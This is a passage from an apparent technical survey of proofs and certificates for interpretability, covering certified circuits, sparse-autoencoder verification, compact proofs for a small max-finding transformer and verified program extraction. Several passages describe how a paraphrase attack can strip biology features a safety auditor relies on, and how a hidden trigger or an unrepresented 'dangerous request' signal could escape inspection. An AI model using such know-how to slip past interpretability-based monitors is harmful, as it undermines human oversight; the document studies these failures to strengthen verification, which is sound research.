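If m is greater than 2δ, the model gives the acceptable answer everywhere in the region. For example, if m = 5 and δ = 2, the model's margin is at least 1. If δ is 3 instead, the bound is −1, and we can't tell whether the model's answer is acceptable everywhere in the region.

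The argument fails if the certificate covers only one logit. In their main tests, Hadad and colleagues bound only the logit of the correct class. If the circuit scores the correct class 9 and a wrong class 4, a certificate with δ = 2 guarantees that the model scores the correct class at least 7, but the model could still score the wrong class 20. They also ran a version on MNIST that kept every logit within 4 of the model's. The certified circuits contained 28.1 of the 31 neurons on average, and a circuit's margin would have to exceed 8 to guarantee that the model gives the same answer.

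Certifying the answer itself was more successful. In another MNIST test, the correct class had to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half of the model's original margin. The certified circuits needed only 12 neurons, but the proof doesn't cover any class other than the runner-up.

The benefit of using a circuit is also unclear. To bound the gap, the verifier has to process the full model, and a verifier that can do that could probably prove the model's margin directly. The best argument for using the circuit is that developers could reuse the certificate. If they had a hundred properties to check, they could bound the gap once and then check each property on the circuit alone, which is smaller. Reading the circuit may also help them decide which properties to check. Both advantages are small while each certificate covers only inputs close to three images.

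### A certificate of stability

A different kind of certificate addresses the problem that circuits change with the dataset used to find them. In February 2026, Alaa Anani, Tobias Lorenz and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security released *Certified Circuits*. The paper's guarantee concerns the list of components in a circuit and covers every dataset made from the original by adding, deleting or replacing up to r examples.

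Anani and colleagues choose a circuit's components by voting across repeated searches. In the default version for image models, they delete each example with probability 0.6, search for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the certified circuit if they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that more than 95% of such searches would select it. They leave out any component for which the results vary too much between searches.

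To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose someone adds one example to the dataset. In 60% of the searches, the random deletion removes it again, and the search goes exactly as it would have without it. The new example can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 40 percentage points, so a component with more than 95% keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. In general, with a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the guarantee covers

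r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. The default settings give r = 1, since two edits could move 64% of the votes. The argument doesn't show that the component would reach 95% again on the edited dataset, only that it would keep its majority.

This method can handle much larger models than verification can, because it doesn't require analyzing what a network does on unseen inputs. With cached calculations, the 1,000 searches take only about 2.4 times as long as one. More can be deleted from larger datasets, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits. The circuits also seem to contain fewer irrelevant parts. A circuit for digital watches no longer included units that respond to hands and wrists, and a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small kept its perfect accuracy with 58% fewer connections.

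But a circuit can be stable without being faithful. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are very hard for ordinary classifiers, the full image model is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits are right 94% of the time, so the circuits must disagree with the model on at least 87% of the photographs. This is partly because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. These circuits may be a good guide to what the network has learned about crocodiles, but they can't support the m − 2δ argument, which needs a small δ.

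### Features that change with the wording

Ladner and Althoff verify language models one layer at a time, which lets them test the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that serve as replacement networks. They first use attacks to look for failures in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

They paraphrased sentences by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before a chosen target word, or asking a language model to rephrase the sentence. They ran the model on the paraphrases and recorded the vector for the target word at each layer. Then they computed the smallest box containing these vectors, with a separate range for each coordinate, and searched it for the point that most changed the 20 most active features.

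They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If s of the 20 features remain, the index is s/(40 − s). Averaged over layers, the index for one-word changes corresponds to 11 to 18 features remaining, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. For full rephrasing, the range is 5 to 14. In the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, only about 2 of the 20 remained.

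For example, when Gemma 2 2B is given a request to "culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", four of the eight most active features at one layer concern biology. An attack within the box for a one-word change, such as "somebody" for "someone", removed all four. A safety auditor who relied on those features to block the request would let it through. However, the attack could use any point in the box, and the point it found might not be the vector of a real sentence. A certificate would have to rule out such an attack, even though a user may be unable to produce it by typing.

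A change in features isn't necessarily the replacement network's fault, because the model may have changed too. Ladner and Althoff found that one-word paraphrases changed the underlying model's predicted next token 21% of the time. Stability isn't sufficient either. A replacement network that reported the same harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable and useless. It also has to match the layer it replaces, so they define a replacement network as δ-equivalent to the model on a region H if, for every vector h in H,

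‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a sparse autoencoder, or
‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest difference in any one coordinate.

Ideally, H would contain every vector that any combination of synonyms could produce at the layer. The region of synonyms described earlier covers every combination at the input, but Ladner and Althoff can't carry it accurately through the layers. Their proofs instead use the boxes drawn around recorded paraphrases, so a combination they did not run could produce a vector outside those boxes.

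The smallest true δ usually can't be found exactly, so the method sets lower and upper limits on it. An attack finds a point with a large gap, which gives the lower limit. The verifier finds the upper limit by trying a value of δ, halving it after each success and doubling it after each failure, until it can narrow down the smallest value it can prove. GPT-2's sparse autoencoders have 24,576 units, but these form a single layer between two linear steps, which the verifier can combine into one much smaller matrix. This reduces the computation for this part by a factor of about 32. Each combination of sentence and layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. For the first layer tested in Llama 3.2 1B, the median δ for one-word changes lies between 0.06 and 0.23.

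### Training a replacement network to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, penalising the size of the set of errors that a verifier would calculate around each training example. This reduced the certified gap by about 90%. It also shortened the explanation by cutting the average number of active features from 74 to 14.

The gap is still large after training. The median certified δ is about 50, whereas the median box extends only 0.69 from its centre in its widest coordinate. Tests with boxes of equal width in every coordinate show the effect of training more clearly.

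| Distance each coordinate can move | Median certified δ, original | Median certified δ, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,100 |

In the smallest boxes, the retrained autoencoder is worse than the original. Training seems to have made its errors on ordinary inputs somewhat larger but slower to grow as the box widens. In the largest boxes, both limits are so high that they guarantee almost nothing. The 90% reduction holds for boxes fitted to particular sentences, in which most coordinates move much less than the widest one.

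Retraining did little for the features themselves. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 can be certified to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The verifier certifies a feature if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. This test is sound but pessimistic, because those others may not all be able to reach that value at the same time, so the true number of stable features may be higher. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2, which is sensitive to paraphrases. If they are right, a better replacement network would not help much, and developers would have to make the model more robust first.

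### Linking the layers

Each of these proofs covers one layer and assumes that the layer's input lies in the chosen box. Ladner and Althoff propose to remove this assumption by linking the proofs. The first box would contain the vectors for every permitted wording of a sentence. For each block of the model, a verifier would prove that any input in that block's box leads to an output in the next block's box. If all these proofs succeeded, the vectors for every permitted wording would stay inside the boxes throughout the model, and the certified δ at each layer would apply to them.

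When a link fails because the output could leave the next box, they suggest several repairs. The verifier can spend longer computing a tighter estimate of the output. Developers can enlarge the next box, although that may break later links, or they can retrain the block so that its outputs spread less. Tightening one block also makes the later ones easier to verify.

So far the links do not hold. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small. The table suggests that this is a serious problem, although Ladner and Althoff call the boxes "a bit too small". When the width of equal-width boxes increases fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, the retrained autoencoder's certified δ rises almost 200-fold.

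A complete chain would not yet deliver the δ that the m − 2δ argument needs. That argument requires a limit on the difference between logits, but δ-equivalence limits the difference at one layer, and later layers can magnify it. Suppose every layer of a 12-layer replacement model adds an error of 0.1, and each layer can at most double the errors it receives. The final error could then reach

0.1 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹¹) = 409.5

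Real layers may magnify errors much less than this, or some errors may cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show that it doesn't happen.

### What a small gap can hide

A replacement network can also be faithful by this definition and still leave out the feature that matters. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a network with too few features may never represent an unsafe feature.

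A small δ does not prevent this, because δ limits each coordinate separately. Suppose GPT-2 represented "this request is dangerous" by adding 0.5 to each of the 768 coordinates. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructed everything except this signal would be δ-equivalent with δ = 0.5. But the missing vector has a length of 0.5 × √768, or about 13.9, and a later layer could easily detect it. The model would then act on a signal that nobody reading the features would see.

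Even with δ = 0, the proof would cover only the numerical match, not the descriptions of the features. Another language model usually writes each description by summarising the inputs that activate the feature. These descriptions can be misleading even when the copy of the layer is exact. For example, a feature that responds to both recipes and some rare trigger may be labelled only "recipes". The certificate also does not cover the trigger if it lies outside the box.

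Ladner and Althoff point out that a gap that stays large despite training is a sign that the replacement network has too few features. But a small gap is not evidence that it has enough.

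## Proofs built from reverse-engineered models

An explanation of a model can also serve as the outline of a proof. Researchers can use what they know about the weights to decide which cases the proof has to check, instead of having a verifier compare a circuit with the model near a few chosen inputs. Gross and colleagues did this for a very small transformer and proved bounds that cover its whole input domain.

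### How the model finds the largest number

The model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has about 8,300 weights, in one layer with one attention head, no MLP and no normalisation. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. Each copy was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. On average, the copies give the right answer on 99.92% of all inputs.

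In a model this simple, only three calculations matter:

- how much attention the last position pays to each of the four numbers
- how much each number, once attended to, adds to the score of each possible answer
- how much the last number adds to those scores directly, without passing through the attention head

There are only 64 possible numbers, so each calculation reduces to a 64-by-64 table, plus small corrections for the order of the numbers.

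The researchers worked out what these tables do in one copy and then confirmed the pattern in the others. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number the head reads. Each increase of 1 raises a number's attention score by about 1.24. Softmax takes exponentials, so this multiplies the number's attention by e^1.24, or about 3.4. The second table mostly copies, meaning that attending to a number adds more to that number's own score than to any other. This fails only for the smallest numbers, up to about 6. The direct contribution and the effect of order are both small. Removing the effect of order on attention left average accuracy at 99.9%.

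Given 40, 39, 20 and 10, the model puts about 77% of its attention on 40, 23% on 39 and almost none on the others. Given 40, 39, 39 and 39, it puts only 53% on 40. Inputs with several numbers close to the largest are therefore the hard ones, both for the model and for anyone trying to prove it correct.

### Turning the explanation into a proof

Every proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that reads a model's weights and returns a number between 0 and 1. The other is a theorem that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy:

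C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′, for every model M′ of this design

Running C on a trained model then gives a proven lower bound. Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs, because the theorem is short compared with a record of the calculation.

The theorem covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings that do not fit the explanation. The researchers' understanding of the model affects only their choice of what C calculates. If they have misunderstood the model, C will probably return a low bound, but it cannot return a false one.

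Two proofs require no understanding of the model. In one, C, the program that computes the bound, always returns 0, so the theorem is trivially true and the bound is vacuous. In the other, C runs the model on every input, so the bound is exact but the proof is as long as it could reasonably be. Any proof between these extremes has to simplify the model, and pessimal ablation keeps the bound valid by assuming the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out.

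Suppose the explained parts of a model put the right answer ahead of a wrong one by 5, and the unexplained parts can shift this margin by between −2 and 2. Mean ablation replaces the unexplained parts' contribution with its average, which might be 0, leaving the margin at 5. Pessimal ablation sets the contribution to −2, which leaves a margin of 3, so the right answer stays ahead whatever the unexplained parts contribute. If they could lower the margin by up to 6, the pessimal margin would be −1, and the proof would have to count the input as a failure even though the model might answer it correctly.

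### Why three distinct numbers are enough

The most successful of the shorter proofs checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues call these sequences pure. Most sequences are not pure, since four random numbers are usually all different, but checking the pure ones is enough to cover the rest.

An example, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple, shows why. The sequence is 10, 20, 40, 30, and we compare one wrong answer with the correct answer, 40. Each number has a weight, which is its share of attention before scaling, and a value, which measures how far attending to it favours the wrong answer over 40.

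| Number | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | −6 |
| 30 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 |

The attention head computes a weighted average of the values, and a negative result means that 40 beats the wrong answer. For the original sequence and the two pure sequences nearest to it, the averages are:

10, 20, 40, 30: (−48 + 12 + 8 + 6)/(8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = −22/15 ≈ −1.47
10, 10, 40, 30: (−48 + 12 + 6 + 6)/(8 + 4 + 1 + 1) = −24/14 ≈ −1.71
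20, 20, 40, 30: (−48 + 12 + 8 + 8)/(8 + 4 + 2 + 2) = −20/16 = −1.25

The mixed sequence falls between the two pure ones. Adding the two pure numerators and the two pure denominators gives −44/30, which is −22/15 again. Combining two fractions this way always gives a result between them if both denominators are positive, as attention weights always are. So if 40 beats the wrong answer on both pure sequences, it must also beat it on the mixed one.

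The same argument works for every other wrong answer, and we can repeat it when three of the numbers need replacing instead of two. The direct contribution makes no difference because it is the same for all three sequences. The order of the numbers matters slightly, so the proof assumes the worst order and the worst positional effect.

Each case is now defined by the largest number, the last number, one other number and how many times that other number appears. This gives about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million sequences. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so the researchers call this the cubic proof.

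C then counts the sequences that the successful cases cover. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 30, and two of the other positions hold smaller numbers. If 35 of the 40 possible smaller numbers pass, the proof covers every sequence that fills those two positions from the 35. The 40 can go in any of 3 places, so the proof covers 3 × 35² = 3,675 sequences out of 3 × 40² = 4,800. An eighth of the numbers fail, but almost a quarter of the sequences stay undecided, because a sequence is undecided if it contains even one failing number.

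### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies in all. The table gives average results over the 151 copies for six of them.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy | Inputs not proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 13,000, all known mistakes |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 10.9 million |
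| Quick approximations of attention and the direct contribution | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 12.0 million |
| Direct contribution approximated, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.000003 | nearly all |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the bound it proves is less than five percentage points lower. It uses roughly two operations per input in the domain, far too few to run the model on each one.

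A proof shorter than this can't check every combination of largest, last and other number, so it has to use the fact that attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller. In one copy of the model, full attention to the largest number usually puts that number at least 7 ahead of every other answer, while full attention to some other number can put a wrong answer about 43 ahead. But a number 1 below the largest gets 3.4 times less attention, which cuts the possible harm from 43 to about 13. The harm is about 1 for a number 3 below and about 0.3 for a number 4 below.

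A number's exact value therefore hardly matters once it is a few steps below the largest. The sub-cubic proof treats all numbers beyond a certain gap below the largest as a single case and assumes the worst about them. It leaves any sequence with a smaller number inside that gap undecided. In this copy the gap is typically between 1 and 5, which leaves about 6.9% of sequences undecided, and the proof's other shortcuts add to that share.

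The operation counts cover checking the proof but not the search for these gaps. Gross and colleagues point out that the simplest way to find the gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, although they think it would be easy to speed up.

The mean+diff trick recovers some of what the shortcuts lose. Suppose the right answer's margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and we want the smallest possible margin without trying every combination of x, y and z. In the model, x could be the last number, y a wrong answer and z the largest number. Let f and g take these values, depending on x and z:

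| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y) | 10 or 11 | 0 or 3 |
| g(y, z) | 0 or 2 | 10 or 12 |

The true minimum of f + g is 10, reached at either value of y. The quickest method adds the smallest f and the smallest g, both 0, and gets 0. That total is impossible, because f is 0 only when y is 2 and g is 0 only when y is 1. The method treats f and g as independent even though both depend on the same y, just as interval arithmetic treats the two x's in x − x as independent.

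We replace f with its average over x, which is 10.5 when y is 1 and 1.5 when y is 2. Adding the smallest value of g for each y gives 10.5 + 0 = 10.5 for y = 1 and 1.5 + 10 = 11.5 for y = 2, so the minimum is 10.5. We subtract the most f can fall below its average, which is 1.5, and get 9. This bound is sound and close to the true minimum, and we can calculate it without considering x and z at the same time.

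The trick works because f depends mainly on y. When f also depends heavily on x, the correction is large and the trick can make the result worse. To decide when to use it, the researchers had to know that the last number has little influence on most of what the model does. In the sub-cubic proof, this knowledge raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The bound in the last row of the table, an accuracy of 0.0000034, is about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. These are probably sequences in which all four numbers are the same. There are 64 such sequences, and the model fails to copy about seven of the numbers reliably, which leaves about 57. The proof handles this case separately because it doesn't matter how the model divides its attention between four copies of the same number. If so, the proof has established only that the model can give the right answer when all four numbers are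 equal.

These rougher approximations also saved almost no computation at this size, since all the subcubic proofs take 2²¹ or 2²² operations. But the computation needed for the parts they approximate would grow more slowly with model size.

### Does a short proof need understanding?

Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs both require and provide mechanistic understanding. To test this, they count the quantities that each proof treats as arbitrary, which they call its unexplained dimensions. Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, so it has 2³⁰ (about a billion) unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof treats the model as a few arbitrary tables with about 2¹⁴ entries in total, and the shorter proofs have 2¹² or 2¹³ unexplained dimensions.

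Most of the reduction comes from noticing that the model consists of separate tables. This follows from the transformer's design and requires no study of the trained weights. The cubic proof relies on one discovery about the weights, that order matters little, but the proof would have been sound without that discovery. Only the shorter proofs need knowledge of the learned algorithm, because their bounds are very weak without it.

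Better explanations seem to give better bounds within the same type of proof. Some proofs replace the attention table with its single strongest pattern, in which attention rises with size. This pattern dominates in all the copies, and on average it is about 620 times stronger than the next one. Copies with a larger ratio between the two tend to get higher bounds. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in this ratio account for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

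The relationship reverses across different types of proof. Proofs that use more understanding give weaker bounds because they also compress the model more, and every simplification loses some detail. A weak bound may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is right but incomplete, or that the proof was too short to make good use of it.

### What 95.3% guarantees

A proved accuracy of 95.3% is more informative than an ordinary average because C divides the inputs into groups and counts a group only if the model is right on every member. The proof therefore guarantees that the model is right on every input in a specific set of about 16 million, which anyone can list from the record of the proof.

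The proof leaves the other 787,000 inputs undecided. The average copy gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong, so it answers more than 98% of the undecided ones correctly. But the proof doesn't identify which ones, and someone choosing the input could always pick an undecided one. Gross and colleagues note that their method can bound the accuracy for any distribution over valid inputs, since they bound each group separately. That bound is 0 for a distribution that falls entirely on undecided groups.

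With four numbers, we could settle the undecided inputs by running the model on each one. This would show exactly which answers are wrong, and the average copy would make some mistakes. No proof can raise the bound to 100% for a model that makes mistakes, so its developers would have to retrain it or prove something weaker than perfect accuracy.

Another option is to let the model answer only when its input belongs to a group that the proof covers. That would be pointless for this task, because identifying an input's group requires knowing its largest number, which is the answer. It might be useful for a task in which checking that the proof covers an input is easier than computing the answer.

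The method is more impressive when there are too many inputs to enumerate. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. There are about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 numbers, and checking them all by brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The argument about pure sequences still works for 20 numbers, so the number of cases grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. But it leaves about 10³⁵ inputs undecided, which this time are too many to check one by one.

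Proofs built from reverse-engineered models can cover a domain too large to enumerate, but this depends on the structure of the task. Finding the largest number takes one comparison repeated many times, and a single attention head can do it with a weighted average. Writing prose is unlikely to have a similarly simple structure, because one word can change the meaning of all the others.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, as many verification tools do, so strictly speaking the guarantee applies to an idealised version of the model. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the effect of rounding, but leave this to future work.

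### Errors that might not cancel

To extend these proofs to larger models, researchers must handle the small errors left by simplification. The attention table in this model is the product of four matrices. Each matrix has one or two strong patterns, which the proof can handle exactly, and a remainder that looks like noise. The product of the four remainders is a table of errors in the attention scores.

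These errors are small. In the copy that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, two entries in the same row of the error table never differ by more than 1.85, while increasing a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale. But to find the 1.85, the researchers had to multiply the matrices together, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. They therefore tried several ways to put an upper limit on the errors without doing the full multiplication.

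| Method | Limit on the difference | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them, then assume the worst about how the results combine | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Find the most that the whole product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, and multiply | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst about how each matrix combines with the next | 97 | 14 |
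| Add up the squares of each matrix's entries, take square roots, and multiply | 2,732 | 390 |

All these limits are valid, but the last one, 97, is so large that the proof has to allow for errors that would make the model pay more attention to 0 than to 63. The proof can therefore no longer show that the model pays more attention to 40 than to 30. When the researchers used this limit instead of one based on partly multiplied matrices, the accuracy they could prove for this copy fell from 64% to 29%.

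All this happens within a single attention head, and the limits grow with depth, as interval bounds do. Imagine a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, where every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 in no particular pattern. Suppose a simplification has introduced an error of 0.001 in each input. If the signs of the errors have nothing to do with the weights, most of them cancel, and the typical error in an output is

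√100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001

so the layer leaves the error about the same size as before. A proof that knows nothing about the signs has to assume that every error pushes in the same direction:

100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01

Each layer therefore multiplies the limit by 10 but leaves the typical error at about 0.001. The limit is 0.1 after two layers, 1 after three and 10 after four. If the right answer leads by 5, the proof works for three layers but fails for four.

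We could tighten the limit by multiplying these layers together, since no set of errors can be the worst case for every output at once. But real networks have ReLUs or attention between their matrices, so we can't multiply the matrices into one. Multiplying would also use up the computation we hoped to save with the short proof.

The leftovers have some structure, so they can't be treated as random noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values of similar size, the largest difference in the error table was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real figure is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. The researchers suspect that the structure comes from training. When the largest number in a sequence is high, the next-largest tends to be further below it, so the model can tolerate larger errors among the high numbers.

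The structure is harmless in this case, but the result shows why a proof can't assume randomness. It would have to rule out any structure that makes the errors reinforce each other, and there may be no short way to do that. Gross and colleagues speculate that for neural networks there often isn't. They suggest replacing worst-case errors with expected ones, which would turn the proof into an estimate.

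Complete proofs may be hard to find even for models that people understand well. An explanation could describe every important mechanism correctly and still leave many small errors, and the proof must assume the worst case for each one. In that case, more interpretability research would help only if it also explained the errors, or if developers could train models with fewer of them.

### Adding an MLP

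The model that finds the largest number has no MLP, while in GPT-2 the MLPs contain about two-thirds of the weights in each layer. The argument about pure sequences relies on the output being a weighted average, so it fails for a model with an MLP. In an MLP, replacing one number with another may change which ReLU units are active.

Researchers have studied this problem in models that learn modular (clock-like) addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes how much earlier explanations left out. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found an understandable algorithm and simple features for every component, but didn't explain how the MLP produces the outputs the algorithm needs. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues showed that such models may learn either of two algorithms, the "clock" and the "pizza". For models without learned attention, they ran the MLP on every input to describe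 what it does.

Running a model on every input is easy for modular addition, since there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. But a list of outputs is no shorter than the function it describes, so it doesn't help with a proof about a larger model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* makes this criticism and looks for a shorter description, interpreting the MLPs as performing numerical integration (finding the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles).

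This kind of description could be useful in a proof because mathematicians already know how to bound the error of such a sum. If a curve's slope stays between -1 and 1, and 1,000 rectangles of equal width cover an interval of length 1, each matching the curve's height at its midpoint, the total error in the area is at most 1/4,000. If each neuron acts as a rectangle, a proof could bound the MLP's total error in one step, without treating each combination of active neurons separately.

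Trained neurons won't form perfectly even rectangles, so a proof would have to allow for their actual widths and heights. It would still have to assume the worst about far less than a proof that treated the neurons as unrelated. This approach is the most promising way around compounding errors because it explains why many small contributions add up to something predictable. But it depends on finding a formula that fits the network, and there may be none for most of what a language model does.

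### Testing rival explanations

Researchers have also used these proofs to judge between explanations of networks that combine two elements of a group, a mathematical structure whose elements can be numbers, rotations or shuffles. One example is the group S₅, which consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

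*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks solve this task with representation theory, which describes the elements of a group as matrices. In this account, the network converts each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices with its ReLU units, and converts the product back into a shuffle. Four lines of evidence support this explanation, which includes the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition as a special case.

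*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiments for S₅ and for S₆, the 720 shuffles of six cards, and came to different conclusions. It explains the networks in terms of cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, we can sort the 120 shuffles of five cards into five blocks of 24 by where the top card ends up. A network could find the right answer by working out which block contains it under several such sortings.

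Further tests of the networks' outputs would not help us choose between these explanations, but a proof might. If an explanation misses something important, a proof based on it has to assume the worst case for the missing part, so the bound will be weaker.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both earlier accounts had left much of the internal structure of group-operation networks undescribed, and proposed a more complete explanation that unifies them. Compact proofs based on this explanation gave strong evidence for it in a large fraction of the networks. In many of the networks where the proofs failed, the researchers looked inside and found that the explanation did not fit.

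The failed proofs are as valuable as the successful ones. Attempting a separate proof for each network showed which ones to examine, whereas an average score over many networks might have hidden that some work differently. A failed proof is still weaker evidence than a successful one. The explanation didn't fit "many" of the networks that lacked a bound, which suggests that it may have fit others whose proofs were too loose to show it.

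These networks have only 14,400 possible inputs, so testing every one would show how accurate they are without a proof. The proofs are useful because they test the explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this purpose, treating the tightness of the bound as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and the amount of computation the proof requires as a measure of the explanation's simplicity. It also lists a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues as another example of the method.

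Because proofs are judged on both accuracy and simplicity, there may be no best proof overall. For the model that finds the largest number, the cubic proof is more accurate than the sub-cubic proof but less simple. "Simple" also has a different meaning here than usual. The three-step account of Mary and John is easy to read, but a proof based on it would have to bound the effect of everything else in GPT-2 small, and nobody knows how to do that without a lot of computation.

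### Limiting the effect of discarded detail

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (February 2026) addresses the leftover errors. It starts from the idea that networks, like natural data, organise information at several scales. In an image, for instance, edges make up shapes and shapes make up objects. An explanation at one scale has to discard the finer detail below it, and the paper proposes developing methods that guarantee a limit on how much the discarded detail can matter.

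The mathematics would come from renormalisation, a set of techniques physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale. We can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule, because most facts about individual molecules have no noticeable effect at that scale. Renormalisation is a systematic way to work out which details matter less as the description becomes coarser, and which matter more and have to stay in it.

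If researchers could prove that details fade in a trained network, errors would no longer compound. Suppose the simplification of each layer introduces an error of at most 0.001, and every later layer at least halves the effect of errors from earlier ones. However many layers there are, the total is less than

0.001 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.002

In the earlier example, where the limit grew tenfold at each layer, it reached 10 after four layers. The difference depends entirely on whether we can prove that a layer shrinks errors, so researchers would have to prove this for real networks.

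So far this is only a research agenda. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* argues that the comparison with physics suggests concrete questions and ways interpretability methods might fail, but it does not claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the physicists' strict sense. A gas is also a convenient example because its molecules have no goals. In a network with a hidden trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a detail that is irrelevant on almost every input can determine the output on one. A correct limit for such a network would have to be large, and a method that discarded the detail because its effect usually fades would miss the most important input.

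## Replacing the network with a verified program

Every proof so far concerns the original network, so it has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out. Another proposal is to turn the explanation into an ordinary computer program, prove that the program is safe, and run it instead of the network. The proof then doesn't have to account for anything the explanation missed, because nobody runs the network.

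The valve controller returned 0 for temperatures from 701 to 720, where the right setting is 10. Suppose a researcher studies it and concludes that it returns 0 up to 500 and 10 above that. This explanation is wrong about the network on twenty inputs, but as a replacement it corrects the network's errors, and anyone can prove its two lines of code correct on all 1,000 inputs. Replacing a network could also remove a hidden trigger that the researcher never knew about, such as the factors of RSA-2048, provided the extracted program contains no test for those factors.

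The program may also perform worse than the network on rare inputs if the extraction misses something the network does well. But a proof about the program remains valid even if the extraction is poor. Developers can therefore measure the program's performance with ordinary tests and use proofs only to rule out the few things it must never do.

### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, not how they run. A network's outputs change smoothly with its weights, so training can improve it in small steps. A search through possible programs has no gradient to follow, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. But once training has found a good algorithm, Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary software to be able to run it just as efficiently, with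 no loss of performance.

The result would be proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and AI systems to discover the algorithm, write the code and prove that it meets the specification. Secure hardware would run powerful programs only if they had valid proofs. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the code, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One checker for general mathematical proofs is only 300 lines of Python.

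They also argue that safety requires nothing less than proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find out how. This is correct, but the proof may be too long to be practical, as it is for some safe networks if NP ≠ coNP. A better argument is that developers need only one program that performs the task and has a short safety proof, as in certified training.

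The program could come from a language model that writes code, or from a second AI system that uses mechanistic interpretability to extract it from a trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a model able to express all its own knowledge as code might need to be about as capable as a human, and that by then it could be too late to make it safe. Extraction may avoid this problem, since the second system can inspect every weight of the network.

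### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, demonstrated extraction on small networks with an automatic method called MIPS. The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a vector that they update after each item:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ is the hidden state, yᵢ is the output, and f and g are small MLPs. For example, to add two binary numbers, the network reads one digit of each at every step and outputs one digit of the sum.

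MIPS first trains networks of many sizes and looks for the smallest one that makes no mistakes on a test batch of 65,536 examples, because a smaller network leaves less to explain.

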